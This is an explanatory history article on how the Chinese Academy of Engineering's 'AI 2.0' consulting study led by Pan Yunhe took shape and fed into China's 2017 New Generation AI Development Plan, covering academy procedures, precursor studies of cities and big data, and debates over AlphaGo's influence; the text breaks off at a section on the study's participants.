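# How the Chinese Academy of Engineering's "AI 2.0" study began, 2015–2016

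## What is the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and how does it run a consulting study?

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), China's national engineering academy, began a policy study called "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China" in 2015–2016. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and the academy's former executive vice president, led the study. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) argued that the internet, sensor networks and big data had profoundly changed the conditions in which artificial intelligence (AI) develops, and he called the stage that followed "AI 2.0". The study turned into work on the national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017.

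### The institution

The CAE dates from 1994; its accounts for 2014, *中国工程院2014年度部门决算* (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2015), mention its twentieth anniversary that year. It has the rank of a ministry and answers directly to the State Council. In its 2016 budget, the CAE described itself as the country's highest honorary and advisory body in engineering (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2016). It can advise the state but cannot issue a national plan itself.

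Members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering hold the title of academician for life. Under the academy's *中国工程院院士增选工作实施办法* (2014), the election rules of the time, a candidate needed a major creative achievement, such as an important invention proven in use or the solution of a key problem in a large construction project. Elections take place every two years. According to China Daily's *Chinese think tank launches recruitment after major reform* (2015), candidates go through two rounds of review in one of nine academic divisions, then a vote by the academy and a check by its presidium. The 2015 election started with 521 valid candidates and ended with 70 new academicians, whose average age was 56. The general assembly of academicians is formally the highest authority, but it meets only every second June, and the presidium leads the academy in between.

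The CAE's charter requires it to study major engineering questions and advise on them. The charter also allows the government to commission the CAE's advice on technology plans and programmes, and ministries did so regularly. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *中国工程院2015年度部门决算* (2016), its accounts for 2015, lists a commissioned study for the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) on how innovation could support industrial upgrading during the 13th Five-Year Plan. MOST had therefore already used the CAE as an adviser when it asked for help with a long-term AI plan in 2016.

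On 9 November 2015 a Communist Party leading group on reform approved a pilot scheme for "high-end" national think tanks and put the CAE in the first batch. The scheme began work in December with 25 institutions, according to the interviewer in *加强智库建设 推进国家治理体系和治理能力现代化* (2017), an interview for the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with Pan Jiaofeng, who headed that academy's policy institute. In 2016 the CAE took on 13 tasks under the scheme. The new status probably gave it a reason to look for large, forward-looking topics as the AI 2.0 study took shape, though this is an inference from the dates.

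### From topic to final report

A consulting project is a policy study that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) organises and academicians lead, for readers in government. The steps below follow the CAE's management rules, *中国工程院科技战略咨询项目管理办法* (2025), which replaced a 2020 version. These rules describe practice ten years after the AI 2.0 study began, so the procedure may have been different then.

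The outline seems to be older than the 2025 text. The performance measures in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's accounts for 2016, *中国工程院2016年度部门决算* (2017), already distinguish "major" from "key" projects, mention separate reviews of proposals and budgets, and refer to research targets in each project's contract. However, the exact thresholds of 2025 can't be assumed to have applied in 2015.

Each year the CAE's consulting committee publishes a guide to study topics. Some topics come from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, or from the CAE's own Party group, which is the Party leadership inside the academy. The committee adds cross-disciplinary topics of its own, ministries send suggestions, and the CAE's divisions collect ideas from individual academicians.

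The applicant is normally an academician. A senior outside expert may apply only if the field is new or the CAE lacks members in it. The parent regulation, the CAE's *中国工程院院士科技咨询工作管理规定* (2025), makes advisory work both a right and an obligation for academicians. Under the project rules, most academicians must lead at least one project or sub-topic every four years, and nobody may normally apply for more than one major project a year.

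The two main grades differ in breadth and in the level of government that they serve:

| | Major project | Key project |
|---|---|---|
| Academicians taking part | at least 10, from at least 3 divisions | at least 5 |
| Usual length | one to two years | up to one year |
| Share of sub-topics that non-academicians may lead | about a third | about half |
| Minimum output for government | one proposal or report to the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | one to a ministry or a provincial government |

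Outside this scheme, the Party group can set up urgent projects in response to central decisions or emergencies, and can let an especially important major project continue for years.

The relevant division organises a review of the proposal's merits, while a specialist body, usually the CAE's Strategic Consulting Centre, examines the budget. The consulting committee makes a recommendation based on the results, and the Party group decides whether to approve the study. The parties then sign a contract, and the CAE issues a notice that releases the money. The date of that notice counts as the official start, but the study's leader may have been gathering colleagues and arguing for the topic long before.

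The central budget funds the studies. Under the 2020 funding rules of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) (*院士科技咨询专项经费管理办法*), the finance ministry places the money in the CAE's budget, the CAE approves the projects, and a host institution, such as a university, keeps the accounts. The funds pay for travel, meetings, data, research staff, and fees for the academicians and experts who advise. In 2015 the CAE spent about RMB 261 million on this work, slightly more than half of its total spending, and approved 120 new projects. That averages about RMB 2 million per new project, but this is only a rough guide because part of the money went to studies from earlier years.

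A surviving contract, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *中国工程院咨询研究项目任务书* (2018), shows how one small study was set up on paper. The academician Zhu Youyong led a two-year project on using science to relieve poverty in Lancang, a county in Yunnan, with a budget of RMB 1.5 million. Zhu took the sub-topic on local industries and skills, with RMB 1 million, and Deng Xiuxin took the one on growing fruit trees, with the remaining RMB 500,000. The county government was the host, so it managed the money for a study of its own county. The contract puts the project in a "division" grade, which the 2025 rules no longer include.

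A large study divides its work into sub-topics. Each has its own leader and a fairly independent task, and the whole team holds joint investigations and seminars to bring the results together.

The 2025 rules do not require a launch meeting, but in practice teams hold them. The CAE's reports of meetings from 2023 to 2026 describe much the same course, though they show later practice, not the rules of 2015. *CAE launches research project on digital intelligence health innovation* describes a meeting in Beijing on 6 June 2023, where the team presented the study's background, sub-topics, tasks, technical approaches and expected results to more than 20 experts. The experts commented on information security, training and technical standards. At a similar meeting for a key project, the academician in charge said the research was at an early and highly exploratory stage (*CAE launches key research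 project on "engineering ecosystem"*). In July 2026 Gao Wen's team presented a project on international cooperation in earth observation, and the experts praised the approach (*Launch Meeting of the International Cooperation Strategic Consultation Project*, 2026).

A single sub-topic can have its own launch. Harbin Institute of Technology hosted one on 18 August 2026 for a task within a larger study of "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth based on advanced technology. A vice-president of the CAE chaired the expert review, and the deputy head of the larger project led the expert panel. This is a sensible way to coordinate a big study, but it provides little outside criticism. All four accounts also come from the organisers, and news items of this kind rarely report a serious objection.

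During a study, the division tracks progress and spending. The team should report findings promptly to the leadership and the ministries, and it must accept any further tasks the CAE assigns. The CAE can therefore give a team a new task partway through a study, which is roughly what happened with AI 2.0 in 2016.

At the end, the team submits a full report and a short version of about 3,000 Chinese characters. Reviewers examine the research and the finances separately. A project that fails either review three times ends, and its leader cannot apply for another project for two years.

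National leaders seldom read the full report, so the CAE also has shorter formats for them. One is the *Academicians' Proposals* (院士建议), which take a recommendation directly to the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The CAE hopes that a leader will respond with a *pishi*, a note written on the document that can prompt ministries to act. Under the 2025 rules, teams should actively seek such notes or try to get their findings adopted in policy.

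### A precedent in manufacturing

The CAE's research had recently contributed to a national plan, Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy that the State Council issued in May 2015. That research, on turning China into a "manufacturing power", began in 2013, and a second phase was running in 2016. From July 2016 the CAE also worked with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other bodies on a strategy for smart manufacturing. Several hundred academicians and experts took part, according to *走向新一代智能制造* (Zhou, 2018), a set of slides by Zhou Ji, who was the CAE's president when that work began. The participants concluded that smart manufacturing should be the main direction of Made in China 2025.

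This later work elaborated an existing plan, so it doesn't show how much of the original text came from the CAE. But the CAE and a ministry organised the study together, an arrangement that gives the eventual users of the advice a part in producing it. The CAE evidently valued the connection, since its self-assessment for 2016 measured its contribution to Made in China 2025 and judged that it had met the target. Pan Yunhe and his colleagues had therefore recently seen an academy study lead to a State Council plan.

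The AI study had a lower profile at first. The CAE did not list it among the projects highlighted in its accounts for 2015 or 2016, although those lists were selective.

### How good is the advice?

The case for the method rests on the academicians' expertise and the CAE's access to material that outsiders cannot see. About 400 academicians took part in consulting projects in 2016, and many of them had built the systems they were advising on. Pan Jiaofeng quoted Xu Kuangdi, a former CAE president, as arguing that only bodies such as the two academies could handle questions that depend on official data or on several ministries acting together.

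There is evidence that the CAE has access to China's leaders, though this access is easy to exaggerate. In *在中国科学院第十七次院士大会、中国工程院第十二次院士大会上的讲话*, Xi (2014) told the assembled academicians that he had read quite a few of their reports and proposals. Opening speeches tend to be complimentary, so the figures for 2016 are more useful. The CAE sent 34 reports and 48 academicians' proposals to the leadership and the ministries that year, and 20 of these 82 documents received a note from a central leader. About a quarter is a high rate for any think tank, but it is much harder to establish what the notes led to.

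The same closeness creates problems. Academicians usually advise on the fields in which they do research, and a finding that the state should invest more in a field may benefit the people who reached it. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's 2024 rules on host institutions (*中国工程院咨询项目依托单位的管理规定*) allow an academician to choose his or her own employer to host the project and manage its funds. Neither the project rules nor the parent regulation of 2025 requires leaders to declare such interests. A defender could reply that people with no stake in a specialised field often know little about it, and that ten academicians from three divisions will check one another's judgement. Such checks help against favouritism towards one laboratory, but they help less against a bias that engineers may share towards the view that a new technology deserves a national programme.

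Teams also have reason to tell leaders what they would like to hear. The CAE's regional institute in Guangdong, 中国工程科技发展战略广东研究院 (2025), offered RMB 1–2 million for each major project in 2026, on condition that the project's recommendations win at least one approving note from a senior official. This provincial rule came a decade after the AI 2.0 study, and the national rules of 2025 are milder. Still, a team working under the Guangdong rule would take a risk by advising against a policy that officials had already embraced. Pan Jiaofeng had a different complaint about Chinese think tanks in general, that much of their advice had been too academic for decision-makers, with too little data and too few workable proposals.

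Outsiders can check only part of this, because many reports are never published. The 2025 rules permit publication "prudently" and within a limited range, subject to secrecy law, and the CAE normally owns the copyright. In its self-assessment for 2016, the CAE appears to count 40 reports as published. It started 116 projects that year, though the two figures cover different sets of studies. The published work is usually a book or journal article that the team has written for a general professional readership. One example is Pan Yunhe's 2016 article on AI 2.0, which appeared in the CAE's flagship journal, *Engineering*.

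## What did earlier studies of cities and big data contribute to the idea of AI 2.0?

In his December 2016 article, Pan wrote that the CAE had recognised the importance of AI by expanding six research areas: intelligent cities, big data, intelligent manufacturing, innovative design, the digital creative industry and an engineering knowledge centre. This account is partly hindsight, because the CAE's reports on the city study from 2012 and 2013, and Pan's slides from that time, discuss sensors, networks and data but never mention artificial intelligence by name. Still, Pan seems to have developed two of the main ideas behind AI 2.0 in the work on cities and data. One was that data networks had become a third part of the world, alongside people and physical things. The other was that AI should help to run large systems such as cities, not only imitate a single human mind.

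### The intelligent-city study

The CAE began looking at smart cities in 2010, and in 2012 it launched a full consulting project on how China should build and promote them, with advice meant for provinces and cities. Pan, then the academy's executive vice president, led the project. His deputy was Mao Guanglie, then a vice governor of Zhejiang province, and Xu Kuangdi was the adviser.

The term "smart city" originally came from IBM, which in 2008 proposed using connected instruments and software to improve services such as transport and medical care. Pan (2013) explained in *iCity in China*, the slides for a talk in Munich, that CAE members disagreed with this concept. They thought city planning was long-term work that required extensive data and knowledge, so they used the name "intelligent city", or iCity. Pan also described a mayor who told an IT company "You don't have the vision of a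 Mayor" after hearing its plan for a smart system.

The study therefore covered much more than IT, including city planning and building, the economy and industry, information infrastructure, and management and services. Pan's slides list the academicians responsible for nine topics in the first three areas, including transport and logistics, housing, smart manufacturing, the electricity grid and sensor networks. Li Guojie, a computer scientist, and Liu Yongcai took "knowledge center" and information processing, which was the topic closest to the later AI study.

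The team met in the cities it was studying. Its second working meeting, in Ningbo on 10 September 2012, was also a workshop with German experts on connected devices, cloud computing and business models. More than 100 people attended, including 13 CAE members (Zhu, 2012, *German Experts Attended Sino-German Smart City Workshop in Ningbo*). The fourth meeting took place on 16 May 2013 in Wuhan, a pilot city for the project. Speakers for 12 sub-teams presented early results to nearly 200 people, and the team discussed a draft of the general report. Pan's main advice was that each city should choose its own objectives to suit its industries (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2013, *The 4th Working Meeting for Advisory Project*). The next day the academicians inspected an education platform and a supermarket scheme for tracing food with two-dimensional codes.

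Pan set out the reasoning most clearly a few years later, in *China's Urban Infrastructure Challenges* (Pan, 2016). China was industrialising, urbanising and building information networks all at once, whereas developed countries had largely finished the first two before they took up smart cities. Pan proposed that Chinese cities start with separate systems for services such as healthcare, electricity and transport. They could then build upward, by combining their data to support predictions and planning, and downward, by adding sensors throughout the city. He compared the result to a layer of "nerves".

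Air pollution was one of Pan's examples. Experts disagreed about the sources of fine particles in Beijing, partly because the city had only about 40 sampling points. His preferred solution was to put sensors in phones or cars, so that residents would collect measurements as they moved around. But he did not expect technology to fix everything, and argued that traffic control could not make up for the poor street layout in newer parts of Beijing. These areas had about 14 road intersections per square kilometre, while Turin had roughly 150.

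The project group published a Chinese volume with Zhejiang University Press in 2015. Pan's English general report followed in 2018, summarising 13 sub-topics and drawing on advice from 47 academicians. The publishers planned 12 further volumes on particular subjects, including *Intelligent City Evaluation System* (2018) by the planner Wu Zhiqiang. A related article, *The City Intelligence Quotient (City IQ) Evaluation System*, counts 38 existing evaluation systems and notes the lack of any common standard. This is in some tension with Pan's earlier advice in Wuhan that the criteria for studying smart cities should not be uniform.

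The study's effect is hard to tell. SHINE's *Smart city boosted* reported that Hangzhou signed a cooperation agreement with the CAE and made Pan its chief adviser. In late 2016 Pan wrote that more than 330 Chinese cities were becoming intelligent cities, but he took the figure from a Nanjing company's website. The study probably joined a movement that was already growing, since Ningbo and Shanghai had started their programmes before the CAE launched its project.

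### From city data to knowledge

The Chinese Academy of Engineering developed its work on big data, meaning data too large and varied for older methods, alongside the city study. In 2014 it approved a study of the big-data industry in the Yangtze Delta, the region around Shanghai. The academy's strategy centre in Shanghai, where Pan was chief scientist, held the launch meeting on 3 September. A university centre for intelligent urbanisation joined the research, so the work on big data and cities already overlapped.

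*Urban Big Data and the Development of City Intelligence* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, June 2016) brought together earlier studies of cities and big data. It defined urban big data as the mass of data that a city's facilities, organisations and residents generate, including sensor readings, government records and business transactions. It also described a sequence in which a city gathers the data on a shared platform, cleans and combines them, looks for patterns, and uses the resulting knowledge to make decisions. Pan and his co-authors borrowed Li Guojie's comparison of big data to honeybees. Bees are worth more to farmers for pollinating crops than for their honey, and data may likewise be worth most for what they do for other industries.

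In this June article, AI is one of several tools for analysing a city's data, along with cloud computing and connected sensors. Six months later, Pan instead made intelligent cities one of the goals AI should serve. The CAE supported the article through major projects numbered 2012 and 2014 and a key project numbered 2015, which suggests that work on cities and data continued until about the time the AI study began.

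Also in 2014, UNESCO set up the International Knowledge Centre for Engineering Sciences and Technology at the CAE in Beijing. Pan described it as the first international cooperation centre for big data and knowledge services. He did not say what the centre had built or discovered, so its contribution to AI 2.0 is unclear. Its creation does show that the CAE wanted to make engineering data usable.

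The remaining precursors had narrower links to the AI study. Intelligent manufacturing was both a topic within the city study and the subject of the CAE's larger work with industry. In the AI 2.0 article, Pan thanks, among others, Wu Cheng and Li Bohu, two of the academicians assigned to intelligent manufacturing. Innovative design was one of Pan's specialities. The digital creative industry appears in the article mainly as a use for AI that works with images, sound and text.

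### Pan's argument for a new stage

Pan began with three setbacks in the history of AI:

- **The Lighthill report (1973).** James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reviewed AI research and found it disappointing. He was harshest about robots, and Pan summarised his verdict as a recommendation to cancel that work.
- **Japan's fifth-generation computer (1982–1992).** The Japanese government tried to build a machine that could reason from stored knowledge, using 1,000 processing units in parallel. By Pan's account it spent $850 million without solving the key technical problems.
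- **Cyc (from 1984).** Researchers tried to write down all human common sense by hand, so that a computer could reason with it. Pan wrote that search engines and big data then proved more powerful, and that the project had begun to decline by the end of the 1990s.

Pan concluded from these cases that AI had repeatedly failed because it did not fit its "information environment", meaning the data, networks and devices around it. He argued that research and this environment both drive AI forward, but that the environment and the social goals that come with it are always the stronger force. On this view, a big enough change in the environment should produce a new stage of AI.

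He then named four changes outside the research field. Phones, sensors and the internet had spread almost everywhere. The practical needs of companies and cities, rather than academic curiosity, now guided AI research. The goal had moved from simulating human intelligence to building systems that combine people, machines and networks. AI also had far more data to learn from, in more forms.

The first change includes what Pan called a "ternary space", or three-part space. People once dealt mainly with each other and with the physical world, but cyberspace is now a third part, and events in any part affect the other two. For example, a traffic jam appears in phone data, a navigation app suggests another route, and drivers then change the traffic. Pan had already applied this idea to cities in his early 2016 article on urban infrastructure, and in December he extended it to the whole world.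 It is the clearest example of an idea that passed from the city work into AI 2.0, but the AI study was already taking shape by 2016, so we can't tell from the order of publication which project used it first.

AI 2.0 is Pan's name for the generation of AI that responds to this new environment and these new goals. He suggested five directions for research:

| Direction | Meaning | One of Pan's examples |
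|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Turning data into knowledge, and knowledge into intelligent behaviour | Software that adjusts 120 variables, such as fans and windows, to save power in a Google data centre |
| Crowd intelligence | Organising many people over the internet to solve problems together | EyeWire, a game in which 165,000 volunteers helped to map nerve cells in the retina |
| Cross-media intelligence | Learning and reasoning from text, images, sound and video together | Programs that write descriptions of videos |
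| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Combining people and machines so that they do better together than apart | Surgery in which doctors and machines cooperate |
| Autonomous intelligent systems | Machines and vehicles that operate with little human control | Unmanned aircraft and vehicles |

Big-data intelligence is the part of AI 2.0 most closely connected to the earlier studies. In his Munich slides, Pan had already proposed discovering new knowledge in city data, and the June 2016 article described how to do it. Crowd intelligence has a weaker connection. The plan to put pollution sensors in phones used crowds only to collect measurements, and Pan's examples in December came mostly from citizen science and websites such as Wikipedia.

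Cross-media intelligence came from Pan's own field. In 2008, four years before the city study, he and three colleagues published a method for searching across media, and the Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan* lists cross-media intelligence among his innovations. The other two directions have little to do with city data. Pan argued for hybrid intelligence by pointing to wearable devices and exoskeletons, and for autonomous systems by pointing to the poor record of robots that imitate animals. He thought autonomous machinery would matter especially to Chinese manufacturing, which connects this direction to the CAE's industrial work. In total, the city and data studies account for the framework and about one and a half of the five directions.

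### Does the argument hold up?

Cyc is the example that best supports Pan's explanation. Writing down common sense by hand was slow, and the web later supplied huge amounts of text from which programs could learn automatically. Pan mistakenly placed the project at Stanford University, but Douglas Lenat started it at MCC, a research consortium in Texas.

The explanation fits the other two cases badly. Pan himself observed that AI was in its infancy when Lighthill wrote. One of Lighthill's main objections was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search can grow far faster than the problem itself. More sensors would not have solved that. Pan concluded from the Japanese project that innovation and software should come before hardware, which is a point about design. Another common explanation is that ordinary computers improved so quickly that specialised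 machines lost their advantage.

Pan's method is also weak because he did not compare his three failures with projects that succeeded under the same conditions. In hindsight, almost any failed project can look like a poor fit for its surroundings. He also said very little about computing power. His leading example of big-data intelligence was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself, which produced much of its data. Better algorithms and faster chips mattered at least as much as the outside environment.

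The more modest claim that cheap data and commercial demand helped AI to advance is convincing, and the language models that companies later trained on internet text are strong evidence for it. But this doesn't show that the environment is always the stronger force.

Whether AI 2.0 is a technical stage depends on how one reads its definition. Pan mentioned technical aims, such as combining learning from data with human knowledge. Pan (2017), in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, went further and called it a "more explainable, robust, open, and general AI". These aims are reasonable, but neither text gives a way to tell an AI 2.0 system from an older one. Many of the examples were existing American products and projects, and the 2016 article ends with a call for China to plan and invest.

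AI 2.0 therefore works better as a label for a research programme than as a stage in the history of the technology. The CAE had done something similar with cities when it took a widely used term, broadened it and argued that China needed its own version. The AI 2.0 label was still useful because it let Pan present several separate fields as one national priority, and the government later used the five directions in its own plans.

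### Risk and the 60-year forecast

The article contains very little about risk. Pan quoted warnings that AI could end the human race or overtake people within a century, but only as signs of public attention, and he did not discuss whether they were right. He acknowledged that deep-learning models are hard to explain, included safety among the needs of crowd platforms, and called for international cooperation on the "appropriate development" of AI. He did not mention job losses, privacy or deliberate misuse. The June article on urban data had been somewhat more careful. It noted that China lacked standard laws on information security and data sharing, and said cities should identify data that involved personal privacy.

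One reason for the omission may be that Pan thought machines could surpass humans in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years, or before about 2076. By November 2026, with 50 years left to run, that forecast already looked much too cautious. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a computer-checked proof of that 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. AI's abilities were still uneven, though, since OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours.

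## How did the study start, and how did it become work on a national plan?

Pan proposed the AI 2.0 study, but there is no known contemporary public record of his proposal, the academy's approval or a launch meeting. The first firm date is 1 September 2016, when the CAE hosted the founding meeting of an expert committee for the "Artificial Intelligent Project 2.0 of China", as it was called in an English notice from Fudan University. The notice, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), gives the date of the meeting and reports that China's leadership had already approved the idea and that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had commissioned the CAE to write an AI strategy looking ahead to 2030.

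Six days before the meeting, a senior scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the other national academy, publicly called for a long-term AI plan, according to Xinhua's *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016). The information about Pan's role at the start comes from a much later source, the author biography for Pan's 2026 book, *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*.

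| Step | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pan proposes the study | Unknown, possibly 2015 | Later account (Pan's biography), which gives no date |
| The CAE approves and launches the study | Unknown | No known public document |
| National leaders approve the idea | By 1 September 2016 | Document of the time (Fudan University) |
| MOST commissions a strategy to 2030 | By 1 September 2016 | Document of the time (Fudan University) |
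| Tan Tieniu calls for a long-term plan | 26 August 2016 | News report of the time (Xinhua) |
| The expert committee holds its founding meeting | 1 September 2016 | Document of the time (Fudan University) |

### The undated beginning

The biography calls Pan the "proposer and leader" of the study. Authors usually write or approve such texts, so this is close to Pan's own account. The claim is believable because Pan had led the city study and was the main public advocate of the term AI 2.0. But neither the biography nor Pan's editorial of early 2017 helps date the start of the study. The editorial explains what AI 2.0 means but doesn't describe how the study began.

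A start in 2015 is plausible. If the CAE followed a procedure like its later approval process, Pan probably began arguing for the study well before September 2016. But this inference is based on how the academy works, and a study with strong support from senior leaders could have moved much faster.

The approach to national leaders is just as hard to date. The only evidence of it is a phrase in the notice from Fudan University, which attributes the approval to "the governor of China". Only China's provinces have governors, so the phrase is probably a poor translation of a Chinese term for a national leader or the national leadership. Without the original wording, it can't be tied to the president, the premier or anyone else.

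"Approved" is also vague. It could mean a formal decision or just a *pishi*, a leader's note that may only ask a ministry to look into something. It's unclear whether Pan's team wrote to the leaders before or after the CAE formally approved the study. Sending the leaders a proposal wouldn't have been unusual for a major project, but getting MOST to act on it was harder.

### From advising to drafting

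By September 2016 the CAE had two related jobs. The first was its own study, in which academicians examined where AI was going and argued that China should do more about it. The government could ignore their conclusions. The second was to prepare a medium- and long-term strategy for MOST. The ministry had already decided it wanted a strategy, but it could still change or discard what the experts wrote.

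This changed the question the experts had to answer. An open study could in principle have concluded that China did not need a national AI programme, or that companies would do most of the work anyway, but a drafting committee had little room to say so. Some of the people who had argued for a strategy were now helping to write it. This made good use of their knowledge, but it left the argument for having a strategy with little independent scrutiny.

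The study and the drafting divided the field in the same way. According to Fudan University, the experts intended to build the strategy from big-data AI, group intelligence, cross-media reasoning and perception, hybrid intelligence, unmanned systems and new applications. The first five are Pan's five directions. Pan's 2026 book, which its publisher presents as the outcome of the academy's study, has chapters on the same six subjects in the same order. The resemblance suggests that the study and the drafting shared a framework from early on, but the book came out almost ten years after the meeting, so it doesn't establish which of them produced the framework.

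It is unclear whether the "project" in the notice, which the committee was drafting, was the national plan that the State Council issued in 2017, the large state research programme that accompanied it, or both. The notice does not mention the State Council. The ministry, the 2030 horizon and the list of directions all match what followed, so it is reasonable to treat the meeting as part of the work on the national plan, but this is an inference.

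Like the CAE, Tan Tieniu, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, wanted a plan. He told a conference in Beijing on 26 August that China should have one to guide AI research for the next decade or longer. According to Xinhua, he argued that China should develop its own system of AI innovation, covering basic theory, core technology and high-end equipment, and could then have a world-leading industry by 2025. He also gave a commercial reason, estimating the global AI market at $127 billion in 2015 and expecting it to pass $200 billion in 2018.

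Tan's speech probably did not cause the commission, because six days is very little time for leaders to approve an idea, a ministry to commission the work and the CAE to assemble a committee. He may have known that a plan was coming and spoken in support of it. The speech shows that people outside Pan's circle also wanted a long-term plan, which makes it harder to credit the plan to one person or academy.

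### Did AlphaGo set off the planning?

A common account starts instead in March 2016, when Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes the match as a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that alarmed the United States into spending heavily on science. On this account, China learned from the match that AI would be critical to economic and military power and that the country was behind the West. The account places the national strategy "only a year later", but the gap was 16 months.

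The best evidence for this comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government. They told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the state's ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*. An August 2017 article on the website of CNAS (2017), an American security think tank, also called AlphaGo a second Sputnik, but it relied on the same two professors, so the two articles count as one piece of testimony. That testimony has some value because the professors were close to the process, but "played a role" is a much weaker claim than "set off".

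AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol almost six months before the CAE's meeting, early enough to have had an effect, and Pan's December article mentioned the match in its introduction. The match could also explain why this proposal succeeded when many others did not. Most of the CAE's submissions in 2016 received no note from a central leader, and a computer's famous victory at Go, a game with deep roots in China, would have made an AI proposal easier to notice. This seems to me the most convincing account of AlphaGo's effect, though it explains the leaders' response more than the origin of the CAE's study.

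The later match can't have started the work. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017, almost nine months after the CAE's experts had begun drafting. That same month, the New York Times reported that China was already preparing a new multibillion-dollar AI initiative, in an article quoted by Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*. The government issued its plan less than two months after the match, as the investor Kai-Fu Lee points out in *AI Superpowers*, and Ke Jie's defeat may have added to the plan's publicity or urgency.

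Creemers, Triolo and colleagues gave a rival explanation, based on the bureaucracy, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). They placed the plan in a long Chinese tradition of central planning, in which officials identify a basic national problem and then work through the smaller problems beneath it. They also thought that MOST, which they described as waning, was driving the plan to stay relevant. AI was useful for this because the ministry could link it to almost every other science programme it ran.

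This explains the form of the plan and MOST's interest in it better than AlphaGo does. It explains less well why the work began in 2016, since China's planning habits and the ministry's worries were both older than that. The two explanations are compatible, since a ministry looking for a new mission could have found the AlphaGo match very useful.

Wang Zhigang, a vice minister at MOST, explained the plan in an interview with Xinhua on 21 July 2017. He talked about economic growth, public services and other countries' AI strategies, but never mentioned AlphaGo. That omission is weaker evidence against AlphaGo's influence than it first appears, because an official presenting a national strategy had little reason to credit an American company's program. Wang also didn't mention the CAE, which is on record as having helped draft the plan.

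Some Chinese specialists already took AI seriously before the match. After the first two games, Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory in Shanghai, said the result was no surprise and compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory, according to Fudan University's *AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, not surprising*. His reaction is weak evidence of what politicians, who had the power to approve a plan, thought.

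If a 2015 CAE document containing Pan's proposal came to light, it would show that the Lee Sedol match did not prompt the study, and that at least some Chinese planning for AI was under way before the match. But it wouldn't show that, without AlphaGo, the leaders would have approved the idea or MOST would have commissioned a strategy. The study might also have begun with modest aims that grew after March 2016.

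The date of the leaders' approval would be more useful. If they approved the idea before 9 March, when the match began, AlphaGo's victory can't have been the reason. A later date wouldn't settle whether it was. The text of the proposal would be even more useful, since it would show which arguments Pan's group thought would persuade the leadership.

### The national plan and its funding

The name changed in 2017. Early that year, Pan still treated "AI 2.0" and "next-generation AI" as the same thing. On 29 June, he spoke at a congress in Tianjin about China's "new generation of AI", according to *How does AI reshape the world?* (Liu, 2017). The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July and released it on 20 July.

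Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from more than RMB 150 billion in 2020 to more than RMB 1 trillion in 2030. *Full Translation*, the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), shows that the plan's opening closely follows Pan's argument. According to the opening, AI has entered a new stage after 60 years of development because of the mobile internet, big data, sensor networks and strong social demand. The five directions follow as the focus of AI's development and appear again among the goals for 2020.

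The CAE's work is the likely source of this part of the plan, given the commission of 2016 and a similarity too specific to be a coincidence. Many governments were interested in big data and autonomous machines, but combining these with "cross-media" and "crowd" intelligence was characteristic of Pan's group.

It is much harder to say how far the influence went. The plan also covers brain-inspired computing, national defence, job losses and personal privacy, none of which is among the five directions. Creemers and colleagues thought that officials had included several passages mainly to satisfy different parts of the bureaucracy. Without the CAE's draft to compare with the final text, outsiders cannot tell which goals and targets came from the academicians and which from ministries. The author biography credits Pan with a "pivotal role" in the drafting, but it comes from an interested party.

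Money came through "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", a set of large state research projects. In his July interview with Xinhua, Wang said a new AI project would join the set and existing research programmes would support it. Pan's biography credits him with arguing for AI's inclusion. In November 2017 MOST announced a 27-member committee, led by Pan, to advise on major decisions in AI, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The appointment is good evidence that the ministry valued his advice, though it came after the State Council had issued the plan.

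Three years later, MOST still named the five directions in the overall aim of its funding guide for 2020, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*. The guide offered about RMB 560 million for 22 research tasks, an average of roughly RMB 25 million each. Most projects also needed other funding. Those on shared technologies or practical applications had to bring in at least two yuan for every yuan from the state, and those on chips and sensors at least one.

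Pan's five directions still described what the programme was for, but the ministry's guide organised the work and spending under four other headings: basic theory, shared key technologies, sensing and chips, and applications.

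## Who took part in the study?

Apart from Pan Yunhe, most of the people known to be linked to the study were senior computer scientists and automation engineers at Chinese universities. No official list of participants is readily available, so the evidence comes from Pan's acknowledgements, a university notice, the authorship of some journal articles and a later government committee.

### Pan's career

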